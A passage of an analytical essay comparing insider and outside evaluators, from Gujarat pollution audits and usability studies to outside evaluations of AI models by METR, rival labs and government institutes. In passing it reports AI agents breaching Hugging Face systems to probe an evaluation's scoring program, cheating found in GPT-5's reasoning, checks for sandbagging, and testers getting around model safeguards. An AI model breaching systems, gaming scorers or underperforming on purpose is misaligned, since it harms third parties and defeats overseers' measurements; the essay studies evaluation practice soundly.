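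To find out how accurate the old system was, the economists also had the colleges measure pollution at some of its factories near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors put 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. An auditor who wanted to falsify a reading without drawing attention would choose this band, because a reading just under the limit passes and looks less suspicious than a very low one.

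Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 29% of readings as within the limit when the colleges' measurements showed they were above it. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. Comparing only these firms' reports with the colleges' measurements gives less certain evidence, because the sample is small, so the difference could more easily be due to chance.

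Deliberate misreporting is the best explanation for most of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges'. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have turned on their filters or run their boilers less that day, which might explain part of the gap. But this can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new system, where factories also knew the date, and it doesn't explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. These results are much stronger evidence of deliberate misreporting than anything in the education or crime studies.

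We can't tell from the experiment which part of the new system mattered most, because the economists introduced all the parts together. Incentive pay may have helped, since reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors began to earn more for accuracy. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have improved reporting much, since an unchecked auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on making up readings. Random assignment without checks would have left auditors open to bribes. Duflo and colleagues think each part depended on the others, which seems right.

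About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up even after an honest audit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

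Duflo and colleagues mention a credit rating agency where an internal team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt products judged them more accurately than the team that issued ratings to paying clients. Both teams had the same employer, but the issuing team was closer to the clients who paid. Like the Gujarat results, this fits Picciotto's distinction between where evaluators work and who controls them.

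### Applying this to AI

The Gujarat audits are probably the closest comparison for outside tests of AI models, since in both cases the organisation being evaluated has usually chosen the evaluator. The audits give a good reason not to treat "third-party" as a guarantee of accuracy, but they don't show that AI evaluators falsify results. Many AI evaluators value their scientific reputation and publish their methods, whereas a Gujarat auditor's report went to a factory that wanted a pass and a regulator that hardly read it.

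Unannounced checks might work even better for AI than for pollution. Pollution changes from day to day, and under the new system the colleges typically arrived ten days after the auditor. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so a second team could repeat a random sample of tests on exactly the same model if the developer let them use the same configuration. If the two teams got very different results, the cause would have to be chance or something one team had done.

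The education results apply to AI models in a different way. A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has its own idea of what a dangerous request looks like. If the same team writes the test, the model may do better on it than on a test written by someone with a different idea, even if no one cheats, much as pupils do better on the 40 words they were taught. A developer can also choose a favorable comparison, such as reporting that a new model fails less often than its predecessor when customers need to know whether it fails too often.

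A developer who runs a programme well in a school trial makes it look better, but in some AI tests better delivery may have the opposite effect. For example, good elicitation makes a model look more dangerous in a test of whether it can help somebody build a weapon. A developer's staff may know best how to elicit their model's capabilities, so their results could be less reassuring than an outsider's even though they have a stake in its release. Which side reports the more favourable result will therefore depend on the kind of test, and it would be wrong to use the 1.7 from education to correct AI companies' scores.

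A more basic limit is that these studies measure how favourable a verdict is, and an evaluator can give a fair verdict while missing something important. Gujarat's auditors reported on a fixed list of pollutants, including ammonia, sulphur dioxide and particulates. The new system made them more honest about those pollutants but gave them no reason to look for others.

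## How can we tell whether two evaluators find different problems?

Two honest evaluators usually miss different things. If an outside team finds a fault that the developer's staff overlooked, we can't conclude that being outsiders helped them, because a second team of staff might have found it too. We need to know whether an insider and an outsider differ more than two insiders or two outsiders do. That requires measuring how much evaluators of the same kind differ. Usability researchers, who study how easily people can use software, have done this since the 1990s.

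### The evaluator effect

In a usability test, people try to do something with a product while an evaluator watches and lists the problems they run into. For *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they detected 93 problems. Only 20% of these appeared on all four evaluators' lists, and 46% appeared on just one. Researchers call this difference between evaluators the evaluator effect.

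The usual measure is any-two agreement, which is the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number that at least one of them found. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues had four researchers watch 16 videos of people booking a flight on United Airlines' website. One researcher listed 14 problems and another listed 17, with 10 in common. They found 21 different problems between them, so their agreement was 10/21, or 48%. Agreement averaged 41% across all six pairs of researchers.

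Agreement can be much lower when evaluators also choose their own methods. Rolf Molich has run a series of studies in which teams independently evaluate the same product. In the first, four teams reported 162 problems with a calendar program, according to Sauro in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* Only one problem was on all four lists, and average agreement was about 4%. Sauro collected 33 agreement figures from the literature, ranging from 4% to 75% with a median of 27%. The typical figure was 59% when evaluators had watched the same participants, but Sauro and colleagues later lowered this to 48% after adding two results from a newer study.

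In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced professionals, in two groups, analysed recordings of people using a website. On average, each reported about a third of the problems that their group found. For problems that at least one member of the group considered critical or serious, the average was 50% in one group and 40% in the other, so the evaluators differed on serious problems as well as trivial ones.

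These evaluators were all usability professionals watching the same recordings. If an inside team and an outside team agree on 30% of their findings about an AI model, the two teams may differ no more than two usability professionals do.

Any-two agreement also depends on how long the lists are, so a low figure doesn't always mean that the evaluators noticed very different problems. In the airline study, the most experienced researcher listed 26 problems and a colleague listed 14. Eight problems were on both lists, so the agreement was 25%. Even if all 14 had been on the longer list, it would have been only 54%. If a developer's staff report 30 faults and an outside team reports three of the same ones, the agreement is only 10%, even though the outside team found nothing new.

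Comparing evaluators also requires deciding whether two reports describe the same problem. In Sauro and colleagues' study, researchers started with 119 reports, merged duplicates, and then dropped 23 entries that were suggestions or observations rather than problems, which left 38 problems. Keeping those 23 would have lowered agreement from 41% to about 36%. Only one of the studies that Sauro reviewed described its method for matching reports.

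The same difficulty would arise with AI models. One tester might report that a model gives instructions for making a poison when asked in Welsh, and another might report the same thing in Zulu. The testers agree completely if we count these as one problem, that the model's refusals fail in less common languages, but not at all if we count them as two.

### What a second evaluator adds

A developer deciding whom to bring in next will want to know how many new problems another evaluator would find. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, proposed a formula for this, often drawn as a discovery curve:

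Problems found by *i* evaluators = N(1 − (1 − λ)^i)

N is the total number of problems, and λ is the chance that one evaluator finds the average problem. One evaluator misses that problem with probability 1 − λ. If *i* evaluators work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − λ)^i, so together they should find about N(1 − (1 − λ)^i) problems.

In the 11 studies to which Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula, λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, with an average of 0.31. Five evaluators would find about 84% of the problems at the average value, 47% at the lowest and 99% at the highest. Nielsen and Landauer thought λ would depend partly on timing, since problems may be easier to find in a rough first design than in a polished later version. An early team may therefore find more problems than a late one simply because its task is easier.

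The formula treats all problems as equally easy to find. Nielsen and Landauer knew this wasn't true but judged the simple version accurate enough for practical purposes, such as deciding when to stop testing. The formula is less suitable for comparing different kinds of evaluator, because a single λ can't represent one evaluator being good at finding what another misses.

Suppose an AI model has 100 problems. Fifty are type A, failures on the kinds of request its developers had in mind when they trained it. The other 50 are type B, failures on requests they never thought of. An insider finds each type A problem with probability 0.6 and each type B problem with probability 0.1. For an outsider, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5. On average, the insider finds 30 type A problems and 5 type B, and the outsider finds 10 type A and 25 type B. Each finds 35 in total, so counting problems would make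 them look equally useful.

But a second insider mostly finds the same problems as the first. Two insiders both miss a type A problem with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they find 84% of the 50, or 42 on average. They both miss a type B problem with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they find only 9.5 of those on average. An insider and an outsider both miss a type A problem with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and a type B problem with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

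| | Type A found | Type B found | Total found | Found by both | Any-two agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two insiders | 42 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 18.5 | 36% |
| Two outsiders | 18 | 37.5 | 55.5 | 14.5 | 26% |
| One insider and one outsider | 34 | 27.5 | 61.5 | 8.5 | 14% |

With λ at 0.35, the discovery curve predicts that any pair will find about 58 problems, which is too high for two insiders and too low for the mixed pair. Three insiders would find only about 60, so in this example, adding an outsider who is no better than the staff reveals slightly more problems than adding two more members of staff.

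I invented these probabilities, so the example isn't evidence that outsiders are useful.

If insiders and outsiders had the same chance of finding each problem, it wouldn't matter which the developer hired. The example shows why comparing insiders with outsiders requires a baseline. An agreement of 14% means little alone, since Molich's calendar teams agreed on only 4%, but it is informative when compared with the 36% for two insiders and the 26% for two outsiders.

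### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two evaluators' lists can also help estimate how many problems both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then make a second catch and count the marked ones. If many of the animals in the second catch are marked, the population is probably small.

Suppose one team finds 40 problems, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding the other problems, its 30 findings are also 30% of the total, so the total is about 100. The general formula is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap, which here gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The teams have found 58 different problems between them, which leaves about 42 unfound.

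Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. Suppose the model has another 50 problems that appear only in conversations lasting several days, and both teams tested only short conversations. The counts of 40, 30 and 12 stay the same, so the estimate is still 100, but the model has 150 problems, and 92 of them remain unfound.

A partial blind spot has a similar effect. The two insiders in the earlier example each find 35 problems and share 18.5, so the formula gives a total of about 66 when the true number is 100. Their developer would think about 15 problems were left to find, when there were 48.5. The insider and the outsider share only 8.5, which gives an estimate of 144. This is too high because the two are good at finding different things, which reduces their overlap regardless of how many problems there are. We can't tell from two lists alone whether a small overlap comes from a large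 number of problems or from different kinds of evaluator.

Software engineers have tried capture-recapture on inspections, in which several people read a document and look for errors. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested it with software professionals at NASA, who read documents with a known number of defects, such as 17 pages of requirements for a cash machine with 29 defects. The estimates of the number of defects tended to be too low. No version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, so Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four, and a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

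*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) also found that the basic method underestimates the remaining faults, and improved it with a correction based on past experience. A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues), found that most evaluations favoured a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others, but that the field still needed practical experience with the method.

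The NASA study compared inspectors with one another, not insiders with outsiders. Still, we would expect low estimates if similar people overlook the same difficult defects. An AI developer who estimates the remaining faults from two internal teams' findings should probably treat the result as a minimum.

Another approach is to plant some faults before testing begins. If testers find 80% of the planted faults, they may have found about 80% of the real ones too. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to an early proposal by Mills, and report the objection that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. If so, testers who find 80% of the planted faults have found a smaller share of the real ones, and this method will also underestimate the total number of real faults.

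### Insiders and outsiders looking for browser flaws

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compares insiders and outsiders who report security flaws in web browsers. Google and Mozilla run bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for such reports. The study analysed 25,358 reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and 6,066 about Mozilla's Firefox. Identifying the outsiders took some effort, because about 650 Firefox reports that at first appeared to come from Mozilla's own team came from outsiders.

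The two groups reported different types of flaw. In Chromium, insiders most often reported memory buffer errors (32.5% of their reports), in which a program reads or writes outside the area of memory it should be using. Outsiders most often reported expired pointers, in which a program tries to use memory it has already released. In Firefox, both groups reported memory buffer errors most often, but they most often found flaws in different parts of the browser. The flaws they reported also differed significantly in severity and programming language. Atefi and colleagues conclude that bug bounties complement the expertise of internal teams.

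That conclusion is plausible, but timing may also explain these differences. In Chromium, 78.9% of external reports concerned stable releases, the versions ordinary people use, compared with 50.1% of internal reports. In Firefox, most external reports concerned stable releases, while most internal ones concerned versions still in development. A flaw in a stable release has often survived earlier testing, so outsiders might report different flaws partly because they look later.

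Payments and the number of people searching may also matter. Both programmes pay more for severe flaws, which gives outsiders a reason to look for them, and critical flaws were more common in external reports than in internal ones. In Chromium, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in stable releases. A group that large will probably find flaws that a small team misses, even if being outsiders gives its members no special advantage. We also have no baseline from two internal teams searching separately, and with this many reports even a small difference can be statistically significant.

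Two groups can also report the same mix of types without finding the same flaw. The rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that a second person reports independently, is a better guide to whether people find the same flaws. In Chromium it was 8.6% for stable releases and 4.3% for development ones, and in Firefox it was 9.3% and 12.4%. These rates could be low because people search in very different ways, but also because nobody can find a flaw again once the company has repaired it. Google repaired flaws in development releases after 12 days on average, compared with 81 days in stable ones. Capture-recapture has the same problem if a developer repairs a model between two teams' tests, because the second team can't find the repaired flaws.

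Atefi and colleagues also checked which flaws attackers had exploited, since finding different flaws is more valuable if those flaws matter. They identified 37 exploited flaws in Chromium, all affecting stable releases, where outsiders did most of their searching. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that appeared relatively rarely in outsiders' reports, though there were only 18 cases.

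### A study that would separate who tests from when

To separate the effect of independence from the effect of timing, internal and external teams would both have to test early and late. A developer could save one checkpoint from the middle of training and another from just before release. Four internal and four external teams would test each checkpoint, making 16 teams in all. Every team would have the same configuration, access and number of days.

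No team should test both checkpoints, because it would remember what it found the first time. The organisers could decide by lot which teams test early and which test late. Matching the testers' skill is harder, but one option is to recruit them all from a single pool and choose by lot who spends the three months before testing on the developer's staff. This would make the groups similar at the start, but it wouldn't reproduce the loyalties of someone who has worked at the company for years and owns shares in it.

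The earlier example shows why all four combinations are necessary. Suppose one insider tests the model and the developer fixes every problem they find. On average, 20 problems of type A and 45 of type B would remain, of which a new insider would find 16.5 and an outsider would find 26.5.

| | Before any repairs | After repairs based on one insider's findings |
|---|---|---|
| An insider finds | 35 | 16.5 |
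| An outsider finds | 35 | 26.5 |

In practice, we often see only the insider's early result (35) and the outsider's late one (26.5). Comparing these makes the insider look like the better tester, while comparing only the late results makes the outsider look better. The two were equally good on the original model, and the outsider has an advantage later because most problems of the insider's type are gone by then.

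Judges who don't know which team made each finding, or when, should assess all the findings. Somebody would first rewrite the reports in a common format so that the writing style doesn't reveal the team. The judges would then repeat each test on the saved checkpoint, drop findings they can't reproduce, merge duplicates and rate severity. Having several judges would help because severity ratings vary a lot. Hertzum and colleagues found that, of the problems several evaluators reported, 24% in one group and 30% in the other were rated critical by one evaluator and minor by another.

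For each checkpoint, the organisers could then compare how many problems each pair of teams had in common. Four internal and four external teams make six internal pairs, six external pairs and 16 mixed pairs. Suppose an internal team finds a given problem with probability *p* and an external team finds it with probability *q*. Two internal teams both find it with probability *p*², two external teams with probability *q*², and a mixed pair with probability *pq*. The average of *p*² and *q*² exceeds *pq* by (*p* − *q*)²/2, which is zero only when *p* and *q* are equal. The sum of these differences over all the problems measures how much the two kinds of team differ. In the example, pairs of the same kind share 16.5 problems on average and mixed pairs share 8.5, a gap of 8.

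Some gap could appear by chance, so the organisers could calculate the gap for each of the 35 ways to divide the eight teams into two groups of four. If being internal or external made no difference, the real division would have a 1 in 35 chance of producing the largest gap.

A gap would also appear if one group were better at finding everything. If internal teams found every problem with probability 0.6 and external teams with probability 0.2, pairs of the same kind would share 20 of 100 problems on average and mixed pairs would share 12, even though the external teams had no special strengths. The teams therefore need equal skill and time, and the organisers should also check which types of problem each group found. A more direct test is to compare how many new problems a fifth internal team and an external team would each add to the findings of four internal teams.

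Sixteen teams would be expensive, and a developer may not want to give that many outsiders full access to an unreleased model. A smaller version would still be useful. Two of the developer's own teams could test the same checkpoint separately, and an outside team could then test it before any repairs. The difference between the two internal teams' findings would give the developer a baseline for judging the outside team's findings, though three teams are too few for firm conclusions.

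## Do outside evaluators of AI models find what developers miss?

Nobody seems to have published a study like that for an AI model. The available evidence consists of one large survey of published evaluations and a number of cases in which outsiders examined something the developer had already looked at. None of these includes a baseline from a second internal team, so for each case we have to ask what the insiders already knew, what the outsiders added, and whether the difference came from independence or from other skills, better access or more time.

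### What developers and outsiders publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares how thoroughly developers and outsiders report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who had tested other companies' models alongside their own.

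Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact.

This comparison measures what evaluators report, which may differ from what they find. A developer might spend months testing a model for bias, fix most of the problems it finds, and publish one sentence about the work. It would compare badly even if it had found more problems than any outsider.

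How Reuel and colleagues collected sources probably widened the gap too. For first-party reports, they searched each developer's website and included blog posts and press releases. For third-party research, they searched the literature for each of the seven subjects, kept only peer-reviewed papers, and added leaderboards and some papers team members knew about. A peer-reviewed paper found by searching for bias evaluations will nearly always cover bias in detail, while a press release about a new model may not mention it.

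Suppose a company tests bias and privacy thoroughly but doesn't test the other five subjects, while a university group tests only bias. If we score the company on all seven subjects and the group only on the one that led us to its paper, the group gets full marks and the company gets two-sevenths, although the company tested more.

Reuel and colleagues also left out the evaluations that UK AISI, METR and Apollo run with developers, because these concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. The gap may be smaller on those subjects, since some system cards describe tests of dangerous capabilities at length.

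It is better established that outsiders can't investigate some subjects at all. Only the developer can report with authority where its data came from, what training cost, what infrastructure it used and who moderated the content. Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. Even a completely independent evaluator can't fill these gaps without the developer's records.

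### An outside estimate of Anthropic's progress

METR had access to many such records when it examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The question matters because dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning if AI makes research much faster. Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which it reaches when AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

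In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models it had by mid-July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic claimed that AI had made research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews, though Anthropic excluded some particularly sensitive topics from them.

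The main result in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. After weighing all its evidence, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been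 surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff estimates were higher still. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

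| Whose figure | Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Less than 2 | The effect of AI on the speed of its research |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Growth in its models' benchmark scores |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 | The same, with newer unreleased models |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 | The same, on an index that includes other companies |
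| Anthropic's staff, informal polls | About 12 | Their own productivity with the best internal model |

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and a person's productivity isn't a direct measure of how fast the company progresses. An engineer who spends half her week waiting for experiments to finish can at most double her output, however much AI speeds up the other half. The outside evaluator was therefore much more cautious than the insiders, although both thought AI was helping a lot.

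The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, and it seems to come from timing. Anthropic finished training two of its unreleased models after the period the August report covers. If an internal team had repeated the calculation in October with the same models, it would presumably have got a result close to METR's.

METR's estimate is also weaker confirmation of Anthropic's than a completely separate measurement would be. METR used Anthropic's index and data, and two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up, so their help probably prevented mistakes. But if the index exaggerates progress, for instance because it covers tasks that are easy to check, both estimates will too.

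A factory wants to pass a pollution audit, but it isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might have welcomed a higher number as a sign of fast progress. But crossing the threshold would have meant that Anthropic should already have taken expensive precautions.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to describe how important the missing evidence was. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder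 to check but thought the company had made the right decision.

McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If so, METR mostly told the public what some insiders already believed. That is valuable, but it isn't evidence that METR found something Anthropic had missed.

### Had Anthropic reached its warning threshold?

METR disagreed with Anthropic more clearly about the early-warning threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then.

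METR had read both the public and private versions of the August report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was below 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

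METR noticed that the public wording was more definite than the evidence. It did not discover anything about the models that Anthropic's staff couldn't have known, since they knew what was in both versions. An outsider without access could not have compared the wording with the evidence. An insider could have, but would have been criticising the company's own public claim. It seems that access made the finding possible and independence made it easier to publish.

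Some of the disagreement may also come from hindsight. Anthropic judged the July models in August, while METR published its view in November, after studying the company for more than two months and seeing newer models.

Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guesses about 80%, but it is very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7, which is below the threshold as Rodriguez describes it. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which is above the threshold. This calculation is crude, but it shows why careful people could disagree about the same data.

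People within METR disagreed as well. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The official review called this only "plausible", though it covered the models of July and Cotra was writing about the situation in November.

### What outsiders missed

Before this assessment, many outsiders had probably underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's explanation is that a clear acceleration would be surprising because progress usually brings diminishing returns and depends on growth in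 computing power. Anthropic's staff had been describing large effects from AI for months.

The outsiders had some reason to be sceptical. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined Anthropic's figure for the productivity of staff who used its Mythos model. One reading of the figure was that AI helped as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and writing, which Redwood thought very unlikely. METR's later estimate is consistent with Redwood's view, because a company can double its rate of progress without its staff becoming four times as fast. Still, if METR is right, outsiders who discounted the insiders' claims probably discounted them too much.

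METR is a useful comparison because it examined the same company under different conditions. METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, partly about whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. It tested the model remotely over ten business days on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In the longer assessment, METR could also see records of the company's progress over several years.

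METR was equally external in both cases and took no payment for either. If its staff became more convinced of the acceleration between September and November, access and time are better explanations than a change in independence, which is unlikely to be the reason. In ten days with a model, evaluators can test it on five tasks but can't tell whether the company's progress has sped up since the previous October.

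Outsiders can sometimes find weaknesses without going so deep. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its judgement that risk was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. It also thought the argument didn't account for a possible substantial speed-up at an earlier stage.

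This fits Scriven's claim that trained evaluators can spot weaknesses in an argument without local knowledge. METR had done its own research on similar surveys and knew how hard it is to get calibrated answers from them. Expertise seems to explain the finding better than independence does, and an Anthropic researcher with the same background might have raised the same objections. METR also had some inside information. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other joint work. A poorly supported conclusion may still be true, and in November METR agreed with Anthropic that risk from the later July models was low.

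Developers also find their own mistakes. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected the category of known chemical and biological weapons, and the company didn't notice it for eleven months. Outsiders were also evaluating Anthropic's models during that time, but the company itself made the problem public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi remarked that Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

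An outside evaluator may need the developer's help to know whether its results are sound. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. It couldn't have got this reassurance from testing alone, but it had to trust OpenAI to answer truthfully.

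### Rivals, government institutes and Hugging Face

Competing developers have expertise and computing power that most outside evaluators lack. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. This resembles Scriven's idea of asking a rival to check the work. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. It also found some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in nearly every model it tested from both companies. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer in a test of factual accuracy, which limited their errors but made them less useful.

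It is hard to tell how much of this was new to each model's developer. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, so it already knew about that problem. The models were also already on sale, and a developer may have missed a fault in a released model or known about it and decided to accept it. Only the developer can say which. Each company also used tests it had built while working on its own models, so a poor score might partly reflect an unfamiliar test.

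Government institutes have concentrated more on safeguards. UK AISI reported in 2025 that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tried, although some newer safeguards took much longer to defeat. Developers would have admitted that their defences were imperfect, so cases where a specific finding led to a repair are more useful. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards because of an attack that government testers had discovered.

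These are probably the clearest examples of outsiders finding flaws that insiders had missed, because the developers said the findings were new and changed their systems in response. But the institutes employ specialists in attacking computer systems, and some had early or unusually deep access. A second internal team with the same skills might have found the same flaws. The developers also chose which examples to describe, and both had reason to show that they work well with governments.

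Hugging Face made the first public report of the July 2026 breach of its systems on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face wasn't evaluating OpenAI's models, but it could see what was happening on its own systems. An outsider may be better placed than the developer to notice harm that occurs outside the developer's network.

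Afterwards OpenAI, Redwood and METR each published an account. On 26 August METR released its investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers. Explaining why agents behaved as they did takes more judgement than establishing which systems they entered, and a company has a stake in the explanation, so a separate account is useful even if nobody disputes the events.

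### Agreement is rarely news

An outside evaluation that confirms the developer's own attracts less attention than one that contradicts it. For example, in covering METR's November reports, ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier and that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. It left out METR's agreement that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Someone who followed the story only in the news would think METR and Anthropic disagreed more than they did.

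METR has agreed with Anthropic on other occasions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR, which had seen the unredacted report, agreed with the company's assessment that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. A few months later, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis could have improved some parts.

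The disputes alone would suggest that outsiders usually find something wrong, so the confirmations are useful evidence too, particularly when the outsider saw the private version and was free to object. But they can't show that there was nothing to find. METR reviewed the company's arguments in these cases, and a reviewer may miss a fault that never appeared in the documents.

Publication can also be biased in the opposite direction, because a developer may be able to stop an unwelcome review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback, none of which affected their conclusions. If another developer vetoed a review, we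 might never learn that it existed.

We can't assume these two biases cancel out, because we don't know how large either is. Most of the detailed cases also involve the same evaluator and developer, Anthropic, which may have been unusually open. A public register would help, as preregistration does in education research. If evaluators and developers listed every outside evaluation before it began, along with its question and the model version, we could at least count how many ended in agreement, how many found something new and how many were never published.

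## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI models?

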